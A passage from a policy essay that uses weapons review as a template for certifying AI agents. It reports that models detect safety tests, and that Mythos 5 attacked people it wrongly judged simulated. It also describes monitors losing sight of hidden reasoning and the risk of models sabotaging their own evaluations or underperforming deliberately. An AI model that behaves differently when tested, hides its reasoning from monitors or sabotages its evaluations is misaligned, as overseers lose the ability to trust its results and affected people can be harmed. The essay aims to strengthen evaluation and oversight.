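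Evaluators have already run into this difficulty. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research found so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

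A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

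A failed test is therefore good evidence against a model, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. A pass is weaker evidence in the model's favour than it would be for a seeker, so tests can support a refusal more firmly than an approval.

More realistic tests would help. AIAIAI.FYI advises software builders to give models realistic tool responses and data, because inconsistencies can reveal that they are being tested. The payments company's tests may look much like the agent's daily work, since they use real bugs in copies of its repositories. The company could also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in the first month of use. A developer testing for catastrophic behaviour cannot easily do this, because it has to invent the scenario and cannot wait for a real one.

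Comparing an AI system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use depends on monitoring, which is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

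IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that developers preserve models' readable reasoning, since much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from it. It also warns that a misaligned model could sabotage its own tests, because developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. An army would face a similar risk if it let a munition's seeker software help design the munition's trials.

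### Weapons review as a template and as a warning

Weapons review is most useful as a template for whoever deploys a model for one job. By inference from weapons practice, the payments company would act like a state buying a weapon. It would declare the use, obtain the developer's test results and run its own tests in its own conditions, rather than accept the developer's word that the agent is safe. It would specify the model version, instructions and permissions in its approval, which would lapse after a material change.

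An obvious objection is the amount of testing required. If 10,000 companies each ran 48,000 tests, they would repeat much of the same work. They could share results for common tasks, but only where the conditions match, and they would still have to test their own permissions and sandboxes. A small company could reduce the work by declaring a narrower use, such as letting the agent write only documentation.

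A more serious objection is that approving a model for specific uses misses dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, no number of approvals for coding will reduce that danger, because a person who wants the weapon will not seek approval. Developers address this risk with capability thresholds and safeguards, which have no good equivalent in weapons review. A certification system would need both these measures and approvals for specific uses. The developer would be responsible for what the model could do for any user, and the deployer for what it does in one job.

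Weapons review is a warning that a duty to assess may achieve little without a standard of evidence. Nearly fifty years after states agreed on Article 36, few are known to conduct reviews. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are stronger in some ways, because a regulator can demand documents from a company and the company cannot overrule it. But a regulator that requires "rigorous" evaluation without saying what the results must show could receive thorough documentation that doesn't support any particular conclusion about how a model will behave.

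A certificate could make matters worse if it certified a model as predictable without listing the conditions. The payments company might then skip its own tests and rely on clean results from the developer's laboratory as evidence about 40 repositories that the developer has never seen.
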